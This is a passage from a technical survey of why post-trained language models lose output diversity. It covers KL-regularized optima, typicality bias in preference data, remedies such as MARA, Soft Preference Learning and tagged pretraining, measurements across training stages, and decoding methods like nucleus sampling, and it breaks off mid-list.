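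The formula also gives the β at which a common answer and a better but rarer one become equally likely. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was almost seven times as likely under the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1. The formula predicted a crossover at β = 0.13. After training, the lower-reward answer was still more likely at β = 0.15, but the higher-reward answer was more likely at β = 0.10.

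When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. This is usually the case in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the reference model writes one valid proof 15 times as often as another, the optimal model does too, whatever the value of β. Lowering β only makes wrong answers less likely.

### Typicality bias

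Human judges seldom reward equally good answers equally, because people tend to prefer what is familiar. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure makes people like things more, and that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting pattern in preference data typicality bias. (The title refers to a prompting method they propose for recovering variety.) They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, and they describe the reward as

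r(y) = true merit of y + α × log π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. A positive α means that judges favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Since exp((α/β) × log π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true merit of y / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only the first factor varies. Raising it to a power γ above 1 has the same effect as sampling whole answers at temperature 1/γ, so answers that were already common become even more common.

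To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Going from one standard deviation less typical than the other answer to one standard deviation more typical raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave somewhat lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

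Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may also assign a higher probability to the clearer or more complete one. Part of the measured α could therefore be a preference for better writing. In a broader check, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across four preference datasets. This check did not hold quality constant at all, so it adds little to the HelpSteer result.

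AI judges may have a similar bias. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge model's preferences had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, so the judge tended to prefer more predictable text. However, the judge compared answers in different languages, and it still preferred some languages when the difference in perplexity was the same.

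With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Two equally good answers that had probabilities of 60% and 40% in the reference model end up at about 94% and 6%. The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because the researchers fitted α to the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the fitted preference corresponds to a whole-answer α of 0.57/200, which makes γ only about 1.03.

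The effect on long answers can still be large, because total log-probabilities vary much more among long answers than among short ones. In the HelpSteer pairs, one standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being preferred by at least 1.42. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, the optimum at β = 0.1 would multiply the relative probability of the more typical answer by 1.42^10, or about 33.

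Typicality bias is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result that equal rewards leave the reference model's ratios unchanged. In the 60% and 40% example, the answers have equal merit, but the more typical one receives a reward that is 0.23 higher. Dividing that difference by β and taking the exponential gives the factor of ten by which the ratio between them grows. A program that checks a calculation gives a familiar solution and a strange one the same reward, so typicality bias should not narrow what a model writes when it is trained on such tasks.

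### Why the direction of the penalty is not the cause

A common explanation for the narrowing is that the penalty usually uses the reverse KL divergence. Textbooks often describe this direction as "mode-seeking", meaning it settles on one peak, or mode, of a distribution. They describe the forward KL divergence, which pretraining minimises, as "mass-covering". If this explained the loss of variety, switching the penalty to the forward direction would restore the variety.

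GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook description comes from fitting a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising the reverse divergence places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward divergence stretches it across both peaks and the gap between them. A language model, however, is flexible enough to represent many peaks, so either divergence is smallest when the model matches the target exactly. In preference training the target is π*, which already includes the effect of the reward. If π* has two peaks, the best model has two as well, but if a small β has removed one of them, the best model lacks it too.

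Using a forward penalty does change the target. The optimum becomes

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the three answers in the earlier table, at β = 0.01, this gives C a probability of 94% and A and B 3% each. That is less extreme than 99.99%, but still narrow, and at β = 0.001 C's share exceeds 99%.

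The direction of the KL penalty still has some influence, because the reverse penalty increases only slightly when a model drops a rare answer. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the penalty's role as more nuanced than the textbook labels suggest, since the penalty affects both the target and how training approaches it.

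### How equal rewards can still lead to collapse

The optimum is where training would end if it ran to completion, but a model can lose variety before reaching it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. At the optimum, the model would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s.

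Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analysed idealised training that maximises the average reward in very small steps. For two answers with current probabilities p₁ and p₂, they proved that

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where a, the advantage, is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. When two answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger boost because training samples it more often. The boost makes it more common still, and its lead grows.

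For example, suppose two right answers start at 30% and 20%, and a single wrong answer starts at 50%. By the time the formula has reduced the wrong answer to 1%, the first right answer has risen to about 82% and the second has fallen to about 17%, even though both always received the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable under this objective. If every answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. The theorem also covers only average reward, without a KL penalty, which would pull the ratio of the two right answers' probabilities back towards the reference model's. This pull is weak when the penalty's weight, β, is small, which may be why most runs in the experiment with 1s and 2s collapsed.

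Their remedy divides each reward by the share of sampled answers that reached the same outcome, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. They added it to GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. On puzzles with many valid solutions, the modified version found 44% of the possible causal explanations and 90% of the possible three-dimensional structures, while ordinary GRPO found 16% and 32%. The method has to count how often each outcome occurs, which is easy for a puzzle. But two essays are almost never identical, so someone would first have to decide which essays count as the same.

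### How the majority's preference takes over

Variety can also shrink because judges disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when a share p of judges prefers one answer and the rest prefer another. The standard reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, represents this disagreement as a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). The optimum then multiplies the reference model's ratio by

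(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the probability of the majority's choice is:

| Judges who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. At those values, a minority of one in five judges has almost no influence on what the model writes. This is useful when the minority is mistaken, because training then removes errors as a majority vote would, but it is harmful when the judges differ in taste, as they might about poetry.

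Xiao and colleagues attribute a related bias to the reference model. At β = 1, the optimal model writes each answer as often as judges prefer it only if the reference model is equally likely to write each one. Suppose 80% of judges prefer the second of two answers, but the reference model is nine times as likely to write the first. The optimal model still writes the first answer 69% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family does not remove this bias.

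Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the majority's dominance, but the table shows that a stronger penalty weakens it, and removing the penalty entirely would give the majority everything. Their more precise complaint is that the penalty combines two terms:

−KL(model‖reference) = entropy of the model − cross-entropy with the reference

The entropy term favours spreading probability over many answers, while the cross-entropy term favours answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Because a single β controls both terms, developers cannot use it to encourage more variety without also holding the model closer to the reference.

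*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, defends preference training on a different measure, the loss of benefit to users whose preferences differ. It attributes the severe losses found in earlier analyses to a mismatch between the reference model and the source of the answers that judges compared. A model could do well on this measure and still give everyone the same answer, so the result does not show whether the model's writing is varied.

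### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the rewards that gives all good answers the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts by setting a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Each good answer y then receives a new reward:

r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

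Rarer answers get a larger bonus, just large enough to cancel their rarity. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives every good answer the same probability, proportional to π_ref(z) × exp(r(z)/β). Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, a threshold of 1.0 would give each a probability of one third at any β.

A drawback of this equality is that the model is no longer more likely to write C than A, even though C scored higher. The method also depends on the reward model to score bad text below the threshold. If the reward model scored a garbled answer above it, the method would add a large bonus to that answer's reward because the answer has a low probability under the reference model.

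In the task with 1s and 2s, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests, with a reward model supplying the scores, and tested it on creative questions. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Model | Reward in training | Reward from a second model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
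|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA nearly matched the best training reward and scored higher with the second reward model, which was not used in training. Its answers varied more in wording and fell into more distinct kinds, although the gain in distinct kinds is modest relative to standard errors of about 0.25. All four trained models scored below the original model on variety of meaning, and neither version of MARA beat GRPO on that measure. MARA may therefore add variety in phrasing but not in ideas.

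### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues instead separate the two parts of the KL penalty. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

average reward + λ × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference

The entropy weight is α in the paper but λ here, to distinguish it from typicality bias. Setting λ equal to β gives ordinary preference training. Raising λ above β increases variety without strengthening the pull towards the reference model. The new optimum is the ordinary one raised to the power β/λ and rescaled, so λ/β acts as a temperature for complete answers.

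Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. At high settings, every step of a long answer is more likely to go wrong, and one strange word can make the rest go wrong too. A temperature for complete answers flattens their probabilities but keeps their order. In the example where typicality bias moved two equally good answers to 94% and 6%, setting λ/β to 6.7 would return them to 60% and 40%. It would also weaken the model's preference for good answers over bad ones by the same factor, which is one reason to expect quality to fall at high settings.

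The researchers tested the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, using a version of direct preference optimisation with separate weights for the two terms. They collected 16 answers to each of 500 requests and plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. In all nine comparisons, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than ordinary training followed by a higher token temperature. In six of them, it also beat every sampling method they tried. Quality eventually declined as λ rose, but the output never became mostly nonsense, unlike the output at high token temperatures.

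Variety also helped with difficult mathematics when the model had many attempts. On the hardest group of grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning outperformed ordinary direct preference optimisation by 10%, or by 4% when the ordinary method used a higher token temperature. It needed only 84 attempts to match ordinary training with 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary training did best because the most likely method was usually right.

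The method also reduced the overconfidence that direct preference optimisation tends to cause. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, moderately increasing λ made the model better calibrated than before preference training, with similar accuracy.

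## At which stage of training the variety is lost

Preference training can reduce the variety of a model's writing, but in some model families most of the variety is lost earlier. Researchers locate the loss by comparing many answers to the same prompts from a base model and from copies saved after each later training stage. The results depend on the data used at each stage and on how the researchers prompted the base model.

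### Early evidence

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a post-trained version. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% for each token. Its random numbers from 0 to 100 clustered on certain values, such as 97, while davinci's were spread fairly evenly. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let text-davinci-002 continue, it often still ended with the same sentence.

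At first, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback for the loss of variety in text-davinci-002's output. A correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that OpenAI had instead trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters gave the top score. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found less variety in text-davinci-002's output than in that of OpenAI's reinforcement learning model. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed, because the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, and OpenAI had not explained how it trained them. If reinforcement learning had made those models' output less varied, fine-tuning on it would have passed the loss on to text-davinci-002.

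Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, avoided this problem by training their own summarisation models. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on Reddit posts and summaries, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post varied much less, and summaries of different posts varied somewhat less. The model also performed better, including on news articles, which it had not been trained on. But as Skobelev and colleagues point out, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety when the models followed general instructions. The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it does not measure how much variety supervised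 fine-tuning had already removed.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the whole process in Olmo 3, whose developers released copies from every stage. They tested 13 models of 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Apart from the base model, the copies belong to three training lines:

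- Think models begin with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follow.
- Instruct models go through the same stages with different data. Their fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from several sources, without written-out reasoning.
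- RL-Zero models skip the first two stages. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts directly from the base model.

For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and removed any written-out reasoning. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and took the average distance between pairs of answers as the measure of variety. Averaged over all tasks, the changes were as follows, in percentage points of the base model's variety:

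| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure of −38 combines two rounds of fine-tuning. The Instruct model started from a model that had lost 62% of its variety, and further fine-tuning on data from more sources restored part of it. This suggests that the Think model became narrow because it learned from only two teachers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two lines also differ in answer format, tasks and starting point. Karouzos and colleagues therefore write that the loss co-varies with the data.

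Preference training reduced variety only slightly in the Think model, which had little left by then, but by 23 points in the Instruct model. Reinforcement learning had a small average effect on both models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, however, it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

The RL-Zero result does not show that all reinforcement learning is harmless to variety. Programs supplied the rewards, so typicality bias did not directly influence them. Training also changed these models much less than it changed the final Think model. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A model that behaves much like the base model will also keep most of its variety. The kind of reward mattered too. Models rewarded for following instructions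 kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

Variety fell more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would conclude that post-training made the stories more varied.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written-out reasoning caused the loss of variety. When they made the Think models answer without it, accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on a set of coding problems, but variety did not recover, apart from small increases on stories and one set of instructions. The narrowing is therefore in the trained weights and doesn't depend on the answer format.

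### Separating wrong answers from real narrowing

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes, since there are many ways to get a problem wrong. Training that removes these mistakes reduces variety without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones.

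Suppose that during post-training, variety across all answers falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and variety among correct answers falls from 0.30 to 0.18 (the numbers are invented). The total drop is 0.20, and the drop among correct answers is 0.12. The narrower range of correct answers then accounts for 60% of the loss, and the removal of mistakes accounts for the other 40%.

The share of the loss that came from real narrowing depended strongly on the task. It was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of coding problems and less than 10% on another. On that last set, however, the researchers also compared the structure of correct programs and found the Think model's solutions quite uniform. A measure of meaning can miss this because correct programs for the same problem do the same thing.

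Majority voting over several attempts also helps less when a model's answers are less varied. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. On algebra problems that two models each solved about 49% of the time, the model with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

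### Better stories of fewer kinds

Stories have no correct answer, so the method cannot separate good variety from bad in fiction, where variety matters most. Karouzos and colleagues used a score that estimates how many truly different texts a set contains. By this score, 16 stories by the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet the language model GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, chose the final models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model.

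The two findings are compatible because each comparison involved only one story from each model, so the judge never read the repetitions. A user who wants a single story benefits from post-training, even though asking for sixteen would produce much the same few repeatedly.

The base model was also a weak baseline. Its developers had not trained it to answer requests, so some of its output may have been off topic or incomplete. This would lower its win rate and inflate its variety score, much as wrong answers do in mathematics. We therefore can't tell from the 97% whether post-training improved stories that were already competent. Human readers might also have chosen differently, particularly if the judge favours predictable text.

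### Whether base models already converge

Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that pretraining creates the convergence and fine-tuning reveals it. They first tested two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 after every post-training stage, sampling 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between answers rose from 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.83 after the last stage for Olmo 3 7B, and from 0.71 to 0.81 for Tülu 3 8B. The prompts with the most uniform answers were nearly the same at every stage.

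Much of the convergence therefore happens before preference training, but the later stages also contribute. In Tülu 3 8B, the distance between answers (one minus their similarity) fell by about a third in the stages after supervised fine-tuning. This comparison left out base models, which need special prompts to give usable answers, so it cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of pretraining.

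Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base and studied its metaphors. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught a fixed form, in which a topic "is a" particular image. None of the 30 was about the five test topics or used the images the researchers expected for them. The model still tended to call time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map, with a weaker tendency to call hope a compass. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of its 100 metaphors.

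The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data and repeated the experiment with different images. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the output. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%.

Another version used food metaphors. Its training data included "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", along with comparisons of language to a potluck, nostalgia to a cupcake, doubt to stale sushi and hope to ice cream. The model went through the data 14 times, and the training and test prompts were the same, yet it adopted none of the food images. It still called time a river in 48% of cases. Updating all the model's parameters, instead of a small set of added ones, gave the same result.

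Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Another of their experiments weakens this conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when it appeared five to seven times in the training data. Seven examples are less than 1% of that small dataset, and millions of answers by one or two teacher models could repeat a stock image far more often. The food metaphors show that a single odd example does little to change a strong existing preference, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of a whole dataset.

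Base models also converged without any fine-tuning. Given a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", they compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before the same opening, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "river" 87% of the time. Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B wrote "thief" 85% and 76% of the time, respectively.

A cheerful offer of help is evidence about who is writing, and a base model continues the text accordingly. The experiment shows that models can write in a narrow, assistant-like way before post-training. It does not show that their writing is less varied than people's writing, because the researchers did not collect human metaphors for comparison. Perhaps most people asked for a metaphor about time would also write about a river.

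Fine-tuning changed some of the model's most common metaphors. With the assistant-like opening, Llama 3.1 8B Base most often called nostalgia a time machine and language a bridge, but after fine-tuning the most common answers were a photograph and a map. The examples in the prompt also affected the answers. After three well-known metaphors, the base model called time a river in 82% of cases. After three less conventional ones, it did so in 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different images.

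### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four post-trained versions of each, on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. Three versions came from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own Instruct model.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, post-trained models gave answers that were roughly ten times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers, or more. They strongly favoured 7, which was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin. When listing ten numbers, the post-trained models usually repeated none, while the base models most often produced three repeats, as truly random lists do.

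In rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, the models played against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. A net score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the scores were:

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
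| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning reduced variety by 45 points and preference training reduced it by another 36. In rock-paper-scissors, preference training reduced variety about twice as much as supervised fine-tuning did. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, made little difference in either game. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that the stage responsible for the loss varies with the data and the task.

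West and Potts also held small poetry contests. On each of four topics, people compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model, the full Tülu 3 model and Llama 3.1 Instruct, with five poems from each. Separate contests judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would reward pleasantness but not originality. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four topics and 15 poems in each contest. The wins also reflect only the best poem in each contest, and the base model's typical poem ranked low on preference.

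These results conflict less with those of Fortier and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. The preference for 7 already exists in the base model, and post-training strengthens it, which is the pattern Fortier and colleagues describe. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A post-trained model has lost much of its variety compared with a base model that continues a plain opening, but it may have lost very little compared with a base model imitating an assistant.

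Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would solve the problem, but Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing the data from more sources.

### Fine-tuned models can also vary too much

Models can also produce too much variety. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues compared four small post-trained models with people on thousands of programming problems that had many accepted human solutions. They measured the structural similarity between pairs of solutions and divided each model's average by the human average. A ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Gemma models too uniform and both Qwen models more varied than the human programmers.

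Their analysis explains how training on a limited sample can cause either error. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token and b the model's average error in each of them over repeated training runs. The chance that two draws give the same token then differs from the true chance, on average, by

variance between runs + Σ b² + 2 Σ p × b

The first two terms are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. The third is negative when the model gives common tokens too little probability. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and every run gives 0.7 and 0.3, the variance is zero, the second term is 0.08 and the third is −0.32. Two draws from the model match 58% of the time, compared with 82% for the true distribution, so the model's output is too varied.

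Further fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. In the survey experiments, typical repetition came within 10% of the human rate after about 3,000 examples. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make repetition worse. One Qwen model started out nearly as varied as people, but early in fine-tuning its answers to one survey repeated at 2.2 times the human rate before recovering.

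Reaching the human level of variety this way requires many human answers to similar prompts. Surveys and programming sites provide these, but fiction rarely does. Matching the human rate of repetition is also a limited goal, because a model's answers could be as varied as people's and still differ from them.

### Changing the training data

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested the effect of the data more directly. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote a narrower range of stories. A parallel test with 8, 12 or 23 kinds of narrative persona gave the same result. Only the range of the data changed within each test, so this is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison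 of finished models. It also supports the advice to use broader data, at least when the change is to a whole dataset rather than a single example.

Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on more examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, where the assistant answers are fairly uniform, made its stories less varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned on responses from a large population and found that more examples eventually restored variety. The results agree because fine-tuning moves a model towards its data.

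Springer and colleagues try to preserve variety by letting fine-tuning change how a model answers but not its range of subjects. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its content, such as a topic, a location or the people in it. During fine-tuning, each example consists of a request, tags and an answer, but the loss excludes the tags. The model learns to write a good answer that fits the tags, and training never directly pushes it towards the narrow range of tags in the fine-tuning data. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, which the user doesn't see, and then a story that matches them.

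The researchers asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label eight features of each, including its setting and genre. They calculated the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the stories are more varied. For the models with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 before post-training, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which recovered about 85% of the lost entropy. Average scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed almost the same.

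Variety stayed close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning when pretraining had not included tags, and it was also low when the model did not write tags before its answer. Because the tags must be included in pretraining, developers cannot simply add the method to an existing base model. The largest model tested was small by current standards, so the method's effect on leading models is unknown.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) compared three methods of training existing models to favour one side of six differences in cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning all made the favoured side dominate the models' ordinary answers. The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly asked to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which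 answer matched it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to take the other side and largely preserved their usual answers. The training data were one-sided by design, so the experiment shows that any of the three methods can cause this damage, but not how much of it occurs in commercial models.

Dierking and colleagues also propose letting developers specify how often each perspective should appear. Reinforcement learning then raises the reward while keeping the model's answers near those shares. In their test, the reward improved on one value dimension while the mix of views on another moved closer to its target. The method relies on a language model to recognise which perspective each answer expresses. This is feasible for two opposing values, but kinds of story are harder to define.

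## What sampling and prompting can recover

Many answers that post-training makes rare still have some probability, so a user may be able to get them without retraining the model. The user can change the decoding algorithm, which turns the model's probabilities into text, or prompt the model to write several answers at once.

### Why the likeliest text is rarely the best

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads. Its probability is 0.6^100, about 11 million times that of any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10^28 have exactly 60. As a result, about 97% of real series of tosses would have 50 to 70 heads.

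Similarly, the most probable next word in a text is often only slightly more probable than the alternatives, and a writer who chose it every time would produce very unusual prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed what this prose looks like by having GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page. Besides greedy decoding, they tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of one.

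| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Human writing had a perplexity of 12.4, which means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about 12 equally likely tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far too predictable, and much of it repeated a phrase until the passage ended. Each repetition made the model more likely to repeat the phrase again. Plain sampling avoided the loops, but its text was less predictable than human writing and included an invented word, "umidauda". Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as a remedy, produced text with a perplexity closest to that of human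 writing.

Any varied source mostly produces sequences that are less probable than its most likely one, as the coin example shows. This is enough to explain why human text is less probable than beam search output. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture instead that the reason is that people avoid stating the obvious, which they may well do.

Text quality is usually highest at intermediate probabilities, because very probable and very improbable text both tend to be bad. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared people's ratings of sentences with the probabilities a model gave them. Ratings generally rose with probability up to a point, then fell, and the most probable sentences were surprisingly poor. The paper calls this the likelihood trap.

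Meister, Pimentel and colleagues applied the idea of typicality to single words in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022). A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy at that point in the text is the expected surprise of the next word. They hypothesized that people tend to choose words whose surprise is close to the entropy. Their sampler starts with the word whose surprise is closest to the entropy and keeps adding the next closest until the words' probabilities add up to a chosen total.

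This requirement differs from the one in the coin example, where only the whole sequence has to be typical. Heads has a surprise of 0.51 and tails 0.92, while the entropy is 0.67. Heads is closer to the entropy, so a strict version of the rule would allow only heads. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that typical sequences and typical individual words have no strong theoretical link in general.

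### Temperature, top-p and min-p on one example

Suppose a model is continuing a story that so far ends with "She opened the door and saw a". In this invented example, five tokens would fit, with probabilities from 40% down to 3%. Another 5,000 tokens would not fit, and each has a probability of only 0.001%, but together they make up 5%. In a passage with 20 such positions, plain sampling would pick at least one unsuitable token 64% of the time.

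Temperature flattens or sharpens all of these odds. Two other common settings cut off the least likely tokens:

- **Top-p**, another name for nucleus sampling, starts with the likeliest token and works down until the probabilities add up to at least p. It drops all other tokens, rescales and draws.
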